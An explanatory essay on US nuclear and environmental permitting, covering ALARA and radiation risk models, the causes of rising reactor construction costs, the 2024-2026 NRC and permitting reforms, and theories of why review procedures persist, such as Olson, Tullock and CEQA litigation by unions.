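Nuclear power operates under prior approval, which means a company may not proceed until an authority says yes. Almost every American plant now running needed two such approvals. The utility first applied for a construction permit, often with a design far from complete. The regulator's staff checked the application against the safety rules and wrote an environmental impact statement, a much more demanding task after *Calvert Cliffs*. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, gave its own opinion, and opponents could argue their objections before a licensing board in a hearing much like a trial. When the plant was nearly finished and most of the money had been spent, the utility applied for an operating licence and went through most of this process again.

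Since 1989 a company has been able to apply for both permissions at once, using a design the commission has already certified. The applicant pays for the review by the hour.

### Risk without a threshold

High doses of radiation cause cancer. Below a few hundred millirem it is much harder to tell whether radiation or something else caused a particular cancer, as Pappas explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (2026). (A chest X-ray delivers about 10 millirem, and 1,000 millirem make one rem.) Regulators fill the gap with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose all the way to zero:

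extra risk of fatal cancer ≈ 0.0005 × dose in rem

Suppose 10,000 people each receive 100 millirem, the annual limit for a member of the public. Their combined dose is 1,000 person-rem, and the model predicts half a death. About 2,000 of them will die of solid cancers anyway, so no study could detect the difference.

If no dose of radiation is entirely safe, a legal maximum is not enough to define adequate protection. The NRC therefore also requires plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep doses below the maximum and "as low as is reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. How far they must reduce doses depends on how "reasonably" is interpreted.

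### What counts as reasonable

In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), the reactor developer Jack Devanney makes the popular argument that ALARA prevents nuclear power from ever becoming cheap. Suppose coal power costs $60 per megawatt-hour and a reactor with sensible precautions could produce power for $40. A regulator who considers any precaution reasonable as long as the plant can still compete may demand another $20 worth. If engineers then make the reactor's power $10 cheaper, the regulator can demand another $10 worth. The price stays at $60, so nobody has much reason to invent a cheaper reactor.

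The American rule differs slightly from that one, which would be terrible. The NRC's guidance calls for comparing the cost of a precaution with the dose it prevents. In *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026), Zhang gives the commission's example of a reasonable limit, $5,200 per person-rem, or roughly $10 million per death avoided.

Suppose a plant could install two shields at $1 million each. The first would prevent 300 person-rem, at about $3,300 per person-rem, and is worth having. The second would prevent only 100, at $10,000 per person-rem, and is not. A cheaper turbine changes neither figure, so the owner keeps that saving. But if the price of shielding halves, the second shield costs $5,000 per person-rem and passes the test, so the owner buys two shields for the $1 million that one used to cost. This test can require the owner to spend savings on safety equipment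 on more protection, but only while that protection is worth the money, whatever the price of coal.

ALARA also concerns radiation in normal operation. The emergency cooling systems and the thick containment building, which account for much more of a plant's cost, come mostly from separate rules about accidents.

Devanney's argument better describes how people applied the rule. In a July 2026 proposal to abolish ALARA, the NRC concedes that people have often applied its dose standards "without a reasonable stopping point". The test of reasonableness gradually became an expectation that plants should reduce doses whenever they could. Plant owners set their own limits on what to spend per person-rem, generally well above the NRC's figure. Fear of enforcement probably explains part of this, since owners can't be sure an inspector will agree with them about what is reasonable.

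Even so, the savings are small. The NRC estimates that its whole package of changes to the radiation rules would save industry about $9.5 million a year, or about one cent per megawatt-hour generated by American reactors. The estimate leaves out benefits that the commission could not quantify, and designers of new reactors may gain more. But ALARA cannot be the main reason nuclear power became expensive.

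### Changing the rules during construction

Accident rules are a better candidate. In March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire destroyed more than 1,600 cables and disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling. The NRC then required plants to separate the cables of backup systems or put fire barriers between them. This was sensible, and fairly cheap for a plant still being designed. But at a half-built plant, engineers had to redraw the cable routes, crews had to tear out finished work, and other trades had to wait.

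Critics call this regulatory ratcheting because requirements are easily added but rarely removed. Each accident or near miss gave the commission a reason to add more. A plant that took ten years to build faced many more new rules than one that took five, so delay led to more rework, which caused more delay.

Interest made each delay much more expensive. Suppose a utility spends $6 billion evenly over six years and borrows at 8%. When construction ends, the average dollar has accrued interest for three years, so the utility owes about $7.6 billion. Just before the plant opens, the regulator requires a change that costs $200 million and takes two years. The delay adds almost $1.3 billion in interest on the existing debt. Including the work and the interest on it, the change costs about $1.5 billion, before the utility pays for replacement power. At 4% interest it would still cost about $760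 million. If the regulator had required the same change in the first month, it would have cost little more than the work itself.

A new requirement can also give a veto to someone other than the regulator. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC required nuclear plants to have workable plans for evacuating the surrounding area. Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant and refused to take part in a plan. The utility finished the plant for roughly $6 billion but never ran it commercially, and in 1989 agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar.

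In 1985 the commission made it harder for itself to order changes to plants it had already approved. It now normally has to show that a change would make people substantially safer and is worth the cost, though cost still doesn't count if the plant needs the change for "adequate protection". The rule somewhat limited the ratchet, but by then American utilities had not ordered a reactor for seven years.

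### How much of the cost was regulation?

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors ever built. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, which draws on their data, reports that American costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after Three Mile Island. Construction times rose from 40 to 60 months to 150 to 200 months. France's standard 900-megawatt reactors typically took 65 to 90 months, and costs rose only modestly within the series. South Korea's costs fell. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

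Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) rejected this conclusion in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They argued that costs had risen almost everywhere since the 1970s, and that the figures for South Korea, the one clear exception, were unaudited and came from the national utility. The French figures left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs, and €23 billion of interest. Other researchers could not check the data at the time, but the Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, now offers them for download.

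The objection about interest is especially strong here, since delay is one of the main ways regulation could raise costs, and overnight costs exclude the interest that delay adds. But none of the objections removes the gap between the United States and France. Something about how Americans built reactors made them unusually expensive, and the international data alone can't show whether the regulator was the cause.

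In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) first checked whether American plants became cheaper to build when a design was repeated. For four standard designs that utilities built many times, costs rose with experience, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest.

They then broke down the increase between 1976 and 1987 for one common type of reactor. About 72% of it came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. The government's cost database listed many causes for the rise in these indirect costs, including new safety rules, constantly changing designs, too little time between design and construction, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale.

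Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell meant to hold in radioactive material during an accident. That cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff interfering with work on site, another 30% to research and redesign, and most of the rest to a decline in workers' productivity that no rule directly required.

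The first 30% leaves out some of the cost of safety rules. Some of the redesign also had safety aims, and confusion over changing rules may have contributed to the loss of productivity. However, the containment building directly accounted for only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost, and it may not have been typical of the rest of the plant. So safety rules were probably a large cause of rising costs, but nobody has shown that they were the largest.

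In a newer model, the regulator accounts for a similar share of the extra cost. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compared a well-run American plant of the 1980s with a typical one. The well-run plant cost $1.5 billion before interest and took 72 months, while the typical plant cost $2.5 billion and took 98 months. They attributed 22% of the extra cost to the regulator and 41% to designers and managers. These shares depend on their choice of inputs and their assumption that the regulator caused all the rework due to incomplete designs. But the well-run plant cost about 40% less under the same regulator, and that difference does not depend on the model.

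### Rival explanations

Nuclear plant costs were rising before most of the rules existed. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that found that costs rose 15% to 20% in the year to March 1968, three years before *Calvert Cliffs*, partly because labour, materials and borrowing had become more expensive.

Productivity on site was also low. In one survey that Eash-Gates and colleagues cite, craft workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they were waiting for tools and materials or because crews got in each other's way. At the two most recent American projects, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. The owners of both had combined licences before the main construction began, so they avoided the old risk of being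 refused a second licence. Vogtle still cost more than twice the original estimate, and the owners of V.C. Summer abandoned it after spending $9 billion.

France and South Korea each had one dominant national utility behind their nuclear plants, while dozens of American utilities hired different architects and contractors, often for a single plant. Even plants with the same reactor could differ in almost everything around it. Forsyth and colleagues cite a government study that found costs were 35% lower when the owner managed construction itself, much as Boston's Green Line became cheaper after the transit authority hired its own managers.

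Demand for new plants also collapsed. American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, fast enough to double in ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell below 3%, which adds about a third in ten years. Many utilities had ordered plants expecting the faster growth, and they cancelled orders or deliberately slowed construction. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island. Slower growth in demand can therefore explain much of why orders stopped, but not why plants already under construction became so expensive.

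### What the regulator achieved

At Three Mile Island about half of the reactor core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. The two million people living nearby received an average of about one millirem, a tenth of the dose from a chest X-ray. No one has documented a death among the American public from radiation released by a commercial power reactor.

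Our World in Data, a research group based in Oxford, has combined estimates of deaths from accidents and air pollution for each source of electricity. The last column shows the estimated deaths from generating about 7.9 terawatt-hours, the yearly output of one large reactor.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per year at one reactor's output |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 194 |
| Oil | 18.4 | 145 |
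| Gas | 2.8 | 22 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Solar | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The nuclear figure includes the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual toll vary widely, but even 16,000 deaths would raise the figure only to about 0.2. The coal figure comes from older European power stations, and plants with modern filters do less harm.

Regulation deserves some credit for nuclear power's low figure. Chernobyl's reactor had no containment building of the kind that American regulators required, and a serious accident in the United States might have ended the industry. But we can't tell from a good overall record which of several thousand requirements produced it. The table also suggests that excessive caution can cause deaths. If a reactor opens five years late and coal plants supply the power in the meantime, the European averages imply almost a thousand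 deaths, which the NRC had no duty to count. That calculation doesn't apply to every cancelled plant, because utilities didn't replace some of them when demand slowed.

### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress tried to correct this imbalance in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The law required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that the commission would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power or its benefits. It also cut fees for developers of advanced reactors and set a 25-month deadline for decisions on some new reactors at existing sites.

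President Trump went much further in an executive order of May 2025, which aims to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. He told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. If the commission misses a deadline, a cap limits the fees it can charge the applicant. He also told the commission to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, saying they lacked a "sound scientific basis".

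By late 2026 the commission had finished several of the resulting rules. One, from October, covers contested hearings, which often took years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) explains that a hearing will now begin soon after the board accepts an objection, while the staff are still reviewing the design. The commission aims to finish most hearings in about a year. Moving from sequential to parallel review shortens the wait without lowering the safety standard. According to the NRC, another October rule lets companies use earlier authorisations by the Energy Department or the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) as evidence that a commercial design is safe. In July the commission had also proposed a broader, 553-page overhaul of licensing, which Patel (2026) describes in *NRC Proposes Landmark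 Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

The commission's response on radiation was more mixed than the president's order. It kept the linear model because it found no accepted alternative, and left the main dose limits unchanged. But it proposed replacing ALARA with fixed steps. Workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year would need training, those who may receive more than 0.5 rem would need individual monitoring, and nobody could normally exceed 5 rem. ASNT, a professional society for industrial testing, reports that the change could take effect in early 2027 if the commission adopts it.

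Fixed steps would give plant owners the stopping point they lacked, but dropping ALARA could also lead to a stricter dose limit for workers. *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal* (McDermott, 2026) quotes Kathryn Higley, who heads the national council on radiation protection, as saying the United States may need to adopt the international guideline, an average of no more than 2 rem a year, if ALARA goes. The NRC had kept its limit at 5 rem partly because actual doses were already well below 2, and ALARA helped to keep them there. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists would rather improve ALARA, since it already allows trade-offs. He also objected to a proposal to let plants plan for emissions of up to 25 millirem a year at their boundary instead of 10.

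A British government taskforce reached a similar diagnosis in November 2025. Led by John Fingleton, a former competition regulator, it reported that the regulatory system had become too cautious and too fragmented. British operators must reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test is designed to favour safety, so an operator may have to spend several times what a precaution is worth. The taskforce's 47 recommendations included clearer guidance on when a risk is low enough, which would make reviewers easier to satisfy. They also included a single commission to make final decisions where several regulators now have a say, which would remove veto points.

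### A regulator that answers to the president

Congress created the NRC in 1974 because its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Critics fear that the recent reforms are undoing the separation of those two roles. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit important rules to the White House for review. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

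The reversal on ALARA gives the critics some support. In 2021 the commission rejected petitions to abolish the principle, explaining that ALARA required reasonable efforts, not the lowest possible dose. In its 2026 proposal, the commission says this description is still true. It now puts more weight on the problems plant owners had in applying the rule, but it took up the question because the president told it to. Zhang reports that the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power and can authorise test reactors of its own, had already dropped ALARA without inviting public comment.

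The outside experts will also have less to do. Under a rule the NRC announced in November, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and on significant safety questions. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee's chairman supports the change. There is little point in having the panel study a familiar design again, but its advice is most useful when the commission's own staff are under deadline pressure.

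Developers also have reason to worry about this, because a reactor takes years to build and should then run for decades, under several presidents. If a president can dismiss commissioners for approving reactors too slowly, a later one can dismiss them for approving any. Owners of half-built wind farms have already seen a federal office quickly reverse its position.

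## Who comes to depend on the procedures

A president can reverse a regulator's priorities within months, but most review procedures outlast many presidents. This is partly because people start businesses, take out mortgages and build careers that depend on existing procedures. They would be worse off if a legislature repealed those procedures, even if they had no part in creating them.

### Small groups with large stakes

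The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) how a rule can survive even when it does more harm than good. He assumed that people weigh what they would give up to join a campaign against their own share of what it might win, and that they know they will enjoy the result even if others do the work.

Suppose a licensing rule costs each of a million tenants $20 a year and earns 50 firms $200,000 a year each. Together, the tenants lose $20 million a year and the firms gain $10 million. A firm can spend $50,000 a year on lobbyists and still gain $150,000, while a tenant who spends an evening at a hearing probably loses more than $20 worth of time. Olson would predict that the firms organise and the tenants don't, so the rule stays.

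American tax returns fit this prediction well. *Kludgeocracy* (Teles 2012) cites an official estimate that people and businesses spend 6.1 billion hours a year on them. In 2002 the makers of tax software agreed to give many taxpayers a free version, and in return the IRS promised not to offer its own. Intuit, which sells the most popular program, lobbied for years against simpler alternatives. The IRS opened a free filing service in 2024, and the Trump administration closed it after two filing seasons.

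Olson added in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that organised groups accumulate in stable countries because they take years to form and rarely disband. Dictatorship and defeat in war had broken up many of these groups in West Germany and Japan, which then grew much faster than Britain. But ruined economies usually grow fast while they rebuild, so the comparison is weak evidence.

The theory also does not easily account for why review laws exist at all. The benefits of clean air are spread very widely, and the industries that had to pay for it were well organised, yet Congress passed one environmental law after another in the 1970s. Public anger and organisers such as Nader can evidently overcome Olson's problem for a while. It returns when attention fades and only people with a lot at stake, such as the homeowners at planning hearings, still follow the details. Frazier, in *From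 Paralysis to Progress*, argues that complicated procedures make this worse because few other people have the time and money to master them.

### The transitional gains trap

Some people defend a rule that no longer earns them anything. In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) tried to explain why many industries with government protection seemed to do no better than unprotected ones, but would still lose heavily if the protection ended.

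Taxi permits were Tullock's main illustration, according to the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis to 1,000 and hands out the permits free. Because taxis are scarce, each permit lets its holder earn $8,000 a year more than the same work would otherwise pay. If investors expect a return of 8%, they will pay

$8,000 / 0.08 = $100,000

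for a permit. The first holder sells and retires with the $100,000. The buyer earns an extra $8,000 a year, but that is only 8% on the money, the same as from any other investment. If the city then lifts the limit, the permit is worth nothing, and a buyer who borrowed $80,000 still owes it.

Passengers were overpaying by at least $8 million a year, so the city should probably lift the limit. But the losses would fall on current owners, who never received the windfall that the original owners got. *Is Tullock Correct about Sunday Closing Laws?* (Moorhouse, 1984) quotes Tullock as writing that such successors "usually will be injured by cancellation of the original gift". Compensating them in full would cost $100 million. Announcing the change ten years ahead would cut each owner's loss to about $46,000, but passengers would pay high fares for those ten years.

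The same can happen with a house. Suppose someone puts down $180,000 on a $900,000 house, and $200,000 of the price reflects limits on building nearby. The buyer paid full price for the benefit of those limits, but a reform that removed the $200,000 would wipe out the deposit. Even some developers are in this position. In Los Angeles, land with permits sold for about $48 more per square foot than land without them, so the buyer of a 20,000-square-foot site paid about $960,000 for the approval. If every permit became automatic, part of that gap would close because land without permits would become more valuable. But more building would also lower rents, which would reduce the price of sites that already had permits.

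The trap implies that recent buyers will resist repeal, but not that they will succeed. Ireland removed its limit on taxis in 2000, after a court ruling, and paid only modest sums to licence owners in hardship. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, nevertheless called the harm from restrictive licensing "usually irreversible". In New York, permits sold for more than $1 million in 2014 and less than $200,000 in 2018, because Uber's drivers did not need them. Many taxi drivers who had borrowed to buy a permit were ruined. These were the kind of losses Tullock described, but the owners could not prevent them, partly because Uber could ask its millions of customers to complain to politicians.

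### What officials get blamed for

Officials own no permits, but they have careers to protect, and those careers do not suffer equally from every mistake.

| | The project would do harm | The project would do good |
|---|---|---|
| The official approves it | Victims are easy to find, and an inquiry or dismissal may follow | People benefit, but few of them know the official's name |
| The official refuses or delays it | No harm occurs, so there is little to give credit for | People lose out, but most of them never learn of it |

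Suppose a project has a 2% chance of doing $20 million of harm and otherwise brings $2 million of benefits. Approving it is worth about $1.6 million on average. Another year of study would halve the chance of harm, which saves $200,000 on average, but would cost the public $500,000 in delayed benefits. The study is a bad investment for the public, but it benefits the official deciding on the project, who halves the risk of a ruined career and doesn't bear the $500,000.

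In the best-known example, from medicine, President Kennedy gave a medal in 1962 to Frances Kelsey, a Food and Drug Administration reviewer who had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Kelsey deserved the medal, but reviewers are not honoured for approving a good drug early. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency, said in 1974 that he could not find any case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

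If officials are slow because they are blamed more for a bad approval than for a delay, they should move faster when the victims of delay can make themselves heard, and they do seem to. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its reviews. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter later found that drugs won approval sooner when the disease had a wealthy patient organisation and more press coverage. Permit applicants, such as the wind developers who sued the Defense Department, are also identifiable victims of delay. But a developer who has lost money gets less sympathy than a patient, and the people who would have lived in an unbuilt building cannot organise a protest because they do not know who they are.

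### Faith in procedure

Some people defend procedures that work against their own aims, and neither money nor blame explains why. *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019) starts with an example. Republicans in Congress had proposed to make federal agencies hold more hearings, write more analyses and face more judicial review. Democrats objected that this would stop agencies from protecting consumers, workers and the environment. If they were right, removing some existing procedures should help agencies protect them. Yet Democrats had no plan to do this, and did not try to streamline the rules even when they controlled Congress and the White House in 2009 and 2010.

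Bagley, a law professor, blames two beliefs that lawyers absorb in training. One is that strict procedures make it legitimate for unelected officials to hold so much power. The other is that procedures keep industries from capturing the agencies that regulate them. Someone who holds both beliefs will respond to each new worry about government by adding a procedure, and will be uneasy about removing any.

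US agencies have had to follow more and more procedures when making rules since 1946. The Administrative Procedure Act of that year required only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but by the 1970s judges also expected agencies to disclose all their evidence. Congress added laws on access to records, advisory committees and paperwork, and in the 1990s more on small businesses and on burdens for state governments. In 1981 President Reagan required a White House office to approve major rules, mainly to restrain regulation. President Clinton, who many people expected to abolish this check, kept it because it was also a convenient way to make agencies follow his own priorities.

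Bagley accepts that procedures do some good and calls choosing among them an "optimization problem", but he complains that people rarely weigh the costs. He thinks agencies earn public trust at least partly by getting results, so a procedure that prevents results can weaken the legitimacy it was supposed to supply. In *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, Kovacs (2019) replies that Bagley does not say where progressives should find the law that binds agencies now, and proposes the text of the 1946 act.

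The faith has some basis, though. The offshore wind developers resumed work because judges made the government explain itself, and a weaker law would have left them with half-built wind farms. The beliefs can also change. The Niskanen Center reports that supporters of the *Abundance* agenda have taken up Bagley's argument, which had few political backers in 2019.

### People whose work is the process

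Consultants write many environmental studies. Congress's auditors reported in 2014 that the Energy Department had paid its contractors a median of $1.4 million per environmental impact statement. Teles describes a "kludge industry" of consultants and contractors who live off complicated government and lobby to keep it complicated. He cites the historian Christopher McKenna, who found that for more than half a century, management consultants advising American governments had regularly recommended a bigger role for consultants.

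Teles, however, draws his examples from management consulting and defence, and the case is weaker for environmental review. A firm that charges by the study may earn more from a hundred short reviews than from ten long ones, so it might gain from rules that encouraged more people to build. Agencies can also come to depend on consultants. An agency that has let its own engineers go, as Boston's transit authority had, cannot simplify a process that only its consultants understand.

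### Lawsuits as leverage

Building trades unions in California use delay to bargain with developers. They challenge projects under CEQA and withdraw the challenge when the developer signs a project labor agreement, a contract that sets pay and hiring terms for the whole project and favours union members. Critics call this practice greenmail. CEQA Developments (2017), a law firm's blog, quotes lawyers who say it typically begins with a phone call from a firm that regularly represents a union.

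Much of the evidence comes from people on the developers' side. CEQA Developments' *CEQA wars the developer strikes back in federal court* (2019) describes a lawsuit in which the developer Icon alleged that two union organisations had made false objections to its plan for 632 homes in the Panorama City district of Los Angeles. *How California Environmental Law Makes It Easy For Labor Unions*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that one carpenters' union had targeted more than a dozen projects in Southern California. Silicon Valley Voice says that two law firms bring most such cases and have made over 100 complaints since 2016, but it takes the number from a website hostile to unions.

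Voice of San Diego's *Union used CEQA against solar projects too* (2015) found that a labourers' union had sued over four solar projects in Imperial County but not over about 20 others. A union that mainly cared about farmland or wildlife would presumably have challenged more of them, although the four may have had the weakest environmental studies. *BACA and unions* (2026), from the environmental law blog Legal Planet, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate, also concludes that unions have used CEQA suits, or the threat of them, to push developers into hiring union labour or paying similar wages.

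The unions defend their aims openly. One Los Angeles coalition states on its website that it fights for fair wages, health care, training and pensions for construction workers, which are reasonable aims in a dangerous trade where contractors compete on price. Union members also live with the same air and traffic as everyone else, and a judge will not overturn an approval unless the city broke the law. The settlement is still hard to defend, because a wage agreement does nothing about any real harm described in the complaint and leaves the neighbours without their best-funded ally. Where there was no real harm, the complaint made future tenants wait unnecessarily.

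Business rivals use the same tactic. *California's Environmental Laws*, from The Truth About PLAs, a campaign against project labor agreements, quotes the Los Angeles Times calling CEQA a "weapon in battles between rival developers". In one case from the 2000s, a landlord with student flats near the University of Southern California sued over a much larger student building that another company planned nearby. Developers have little protection against such suits. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a racketeering claim by Hollywood hotel developers against a neighbouring property owner who had sued over several of their projects. The court found that the suits were not "objectively baseless", so the owner's motive did not matter.

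The unions' leverage has also shaped attempts to reduce it. By 2023 legislators had passed several laws to speed up housing, but most of the important ones included union labour or wage requirements, as Legal Planet explains. The unions demanded these even in bills that did not mention CEQA, because by-right approval takes a project outside the act. Since the housing laws did pass, a developers' lawyer overstated the case that year by telling the Daily Journal, in *Unions are exploiting CEQA to pressure developers, lawyers say*, that the building trades had defeated every bill that would have meaningfully reformed CEQA.

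In 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce offered the unions a similar trade. Its ballot measure, Proposition 45, set deadlines for environmental reviews and lawsuits over housing, transit, water and other "essential" projects, and applied labour standards to those projects. Legal Planet had expected this to win over the building trades, but they helped to pay for the campaign against it. The measure could be amended only by a two-thirds vote of the legislature, but most of its labour standards were references to other laws, which a simple majority could perhaps weaken later. The unions would have given up a lasting power to delay projects in return for wage rules that legislators might later weaken.

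### Layering

Reformers who cannot buy out or defeat a rule's defenders often leave the rule alone and add something on top of it. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen call this layering in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), a book on how institutions change gradually. Teles argues that American government does so much of it because a legislator who can block a bill usually lets it pass in exchange for something, so a veto point works "more like a toll booth". Often the legislator demands that an existing programme survive unharmed. If Teles is right, a legislature with many veto points will pass more complicated laws, but not necessarily fewer.

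His clearest example is federal money for schools. Conservatives could not stop the funding, so they insisted on splitting it into many small programmes, which they expected to grow more slowly than one large grant. But each programme gained its own supporters, who together have made the programmes almost impossible to simplify.

California's housing reforms have followed the same course. Legislators left CEQA in place and added faster routes around it, each with its own conditions. Proposition 45 would have added another, and developers would have needed a lawyer to work out which procedure applied. The measure's labour provisions would have held housing projects more than 85 feet tall to one existing law, lower ones to the 2025 exemption for infill housing, and anything other than housing to a third law.

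### Interest or inattention

Organised money does not always decide which procedures survive. With about 76% of the votes counted, Proposition 45 was losing by 55.7% to 44.3%, although its supporters had outspent its opponents. *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape* (Reyes-Velarde, 2026) reports that supporters spent $41 million and opponents $30 million. *Powerful Interests Aim to Weaken California's Landmark Environmental Law* (Gross, 2026) puts the supporters' spending at more than $56 million.

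Hardly any of the people who voted no can have earned money from CEQA lawsuits, and the opponents' largest donor was a philanthropist who gave $10 million. Both facts count against the interest theory. Its supporters can fairly reply that unions helped fund the opposition, and that a rule is easier to defend than to change because unsure voters tend to vote no.

Pro-housing groups had wanted to change CEQA for years, but Christopher (2026), in *Why are pro-housing groups split on Proposition 45?*, found that some opposed the measure and the two main organisations were neutral. They worried that it would encourage low-density building at the edges of cities. Some support for review procedures therefore comes from people who have thought about what the procedures block and want to keep blocking some of it.

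Other procedures survive because hardly anyone thinks about them. Bagley observed in 2019 that there was "zero public pressure" to repeal the procedural laws of the 1990s. The Pentagon's nearly 500 reporting mandates have few passionate defenders either. If inattention is what preserves such rules, proposals to drop them should meet less resistance than if interested groups were defending them. Congress came close to testing this in 1995, when it passed a law ending most regular reports from federal agencies after about four years unless it acted to keep them. It kept many and let the rest lapse.

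Nobody seems to have run the same test on environmental review or planning law as a whole, so the share of their rules that survive through neglect is unknown. The two explanations also overlap, because a rule can survive through neglect when it costs each person little. Olson's tenants would seem inattentive if asked about a rule that costs each of them $20. A company knows which regulation costs it money and complains, but few people outside an agency notice when its staff spend a year answering comments.

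## How veto points have been removed

In the month that Californians turned against Proposition 45, the US Senate passed the largest change to federal permitting in decades. So defenders of a procedure sometimes lose, but reforms differ considerably in what they remove.

| What the reform changes | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal commission approves a power line that a state has left undecided | Someone must still approve the line |
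| How long they have | An agency must finish its study by a set date | The agency can still refuse |
| Who may sue | Only people who commented on a project can challenge it | Those people can still sue |
| What a court may do | A judge can order a better study but cannot stop work | The agency must still write the study |
| Whether discretion exists | A city must permit any garden cottage that meets the code | The written code |

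Abolishing discretion goes furthest, because it leaves hearings and courts with almost nothing to decide.

### *Seven County* and the missing rulebook

The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, approved the Utah oil railway in 2021. Eagle County in Colorado, which expected more oil trains, sued along with environmental groups. In 2023 an appeals court overturned the approval, largely because the board's study had not properly analysed the extra drilling at one end of the journey and the refining at the other.

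The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that the board did not have to study separate projects that the railway might encourage, such as new oil wells. He wrote that judges should give agencies "substantial deference" over which effects to cover and in how much detail, and that a flawed study justifies canceling an approval only if a better one might have changed the agency's decision. The other three justices reached the same result on the narrower ground that the board had no power to reject a railway because of what other companies would do with the oil.

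The ruling makes omissions less risky, which removes much of the reason for litigation-proofing. But the board can now approve the track without studying the emissions from the oil, which are probably the railway's largest environmental effect.

The Council on Environmental Quality's rules for these studies, which had bound federal agencies since 1978, disappeared even faster. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump told the council to propose withdrawing them, and they lapsed that April. Two courts had recently concluded that the council never had the power to issue binding rules. Each agency then wrote its own procedures, and several dropped the requirement to invite comments on draft studies. This may suit a project that needs approval from only one agency, but a project like SunZia would have to satisfy several agencies with different rules.

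### The 2026 act: lawsuits and reviews

Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 30 September 2026. The Senate passed it 62–33 on 19 November, and the House passed it 249–176 on 1 December. President Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

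Opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue over its environmental review instead of six years. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) calls this the sharpest single change in the law. Bookbinder, one of the law's fiercest critics, disagrees in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a lawyer's memo on the October version of the bill. The memo argues that 150 days is enough for anyone who has followed a review to decide whether to sue, and that plaintiffs sue quickly anyway. But the group that sued over the Smokey Project did so at least eight months after the Forest Service finished its assessment.

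Under the bill, plaintiffs can sue only if they commented on the project and allege "direct harm", a term that Bookbinder says the bill left undefined. They can also sue only over issues they raised themselves, whereas before they could rely on anyone's comment. If one resident comments on noise and another on drinking water, and the second decides not to sue, the first cannot sue over drinking water.

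The most important change limits what a court may do. A judge who finds a study inadequate can only send it back to the agency, and the permit stays valid while the agency corrects it. A NEPA violation alone no longer justifies a preliminary injunction. For the developer who lost $2 million with each month of delay, the threat of a lawsuit was worth about $44 million to opponents. About $6 million of that came from the risk that a judge would order another year of study, and this part disappears if work can continue. The other $38 million disappears only if lenders stop waiting for the case to end, and they now have good reason to stop.

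How much time this saves is uncertain. Joule Post cites research for Resources for the Future that found wind and solar projects took 53 months to start operating when opponents sued and 38 months when they did not. The lawsuits may not have caused the whole 15-month gap.

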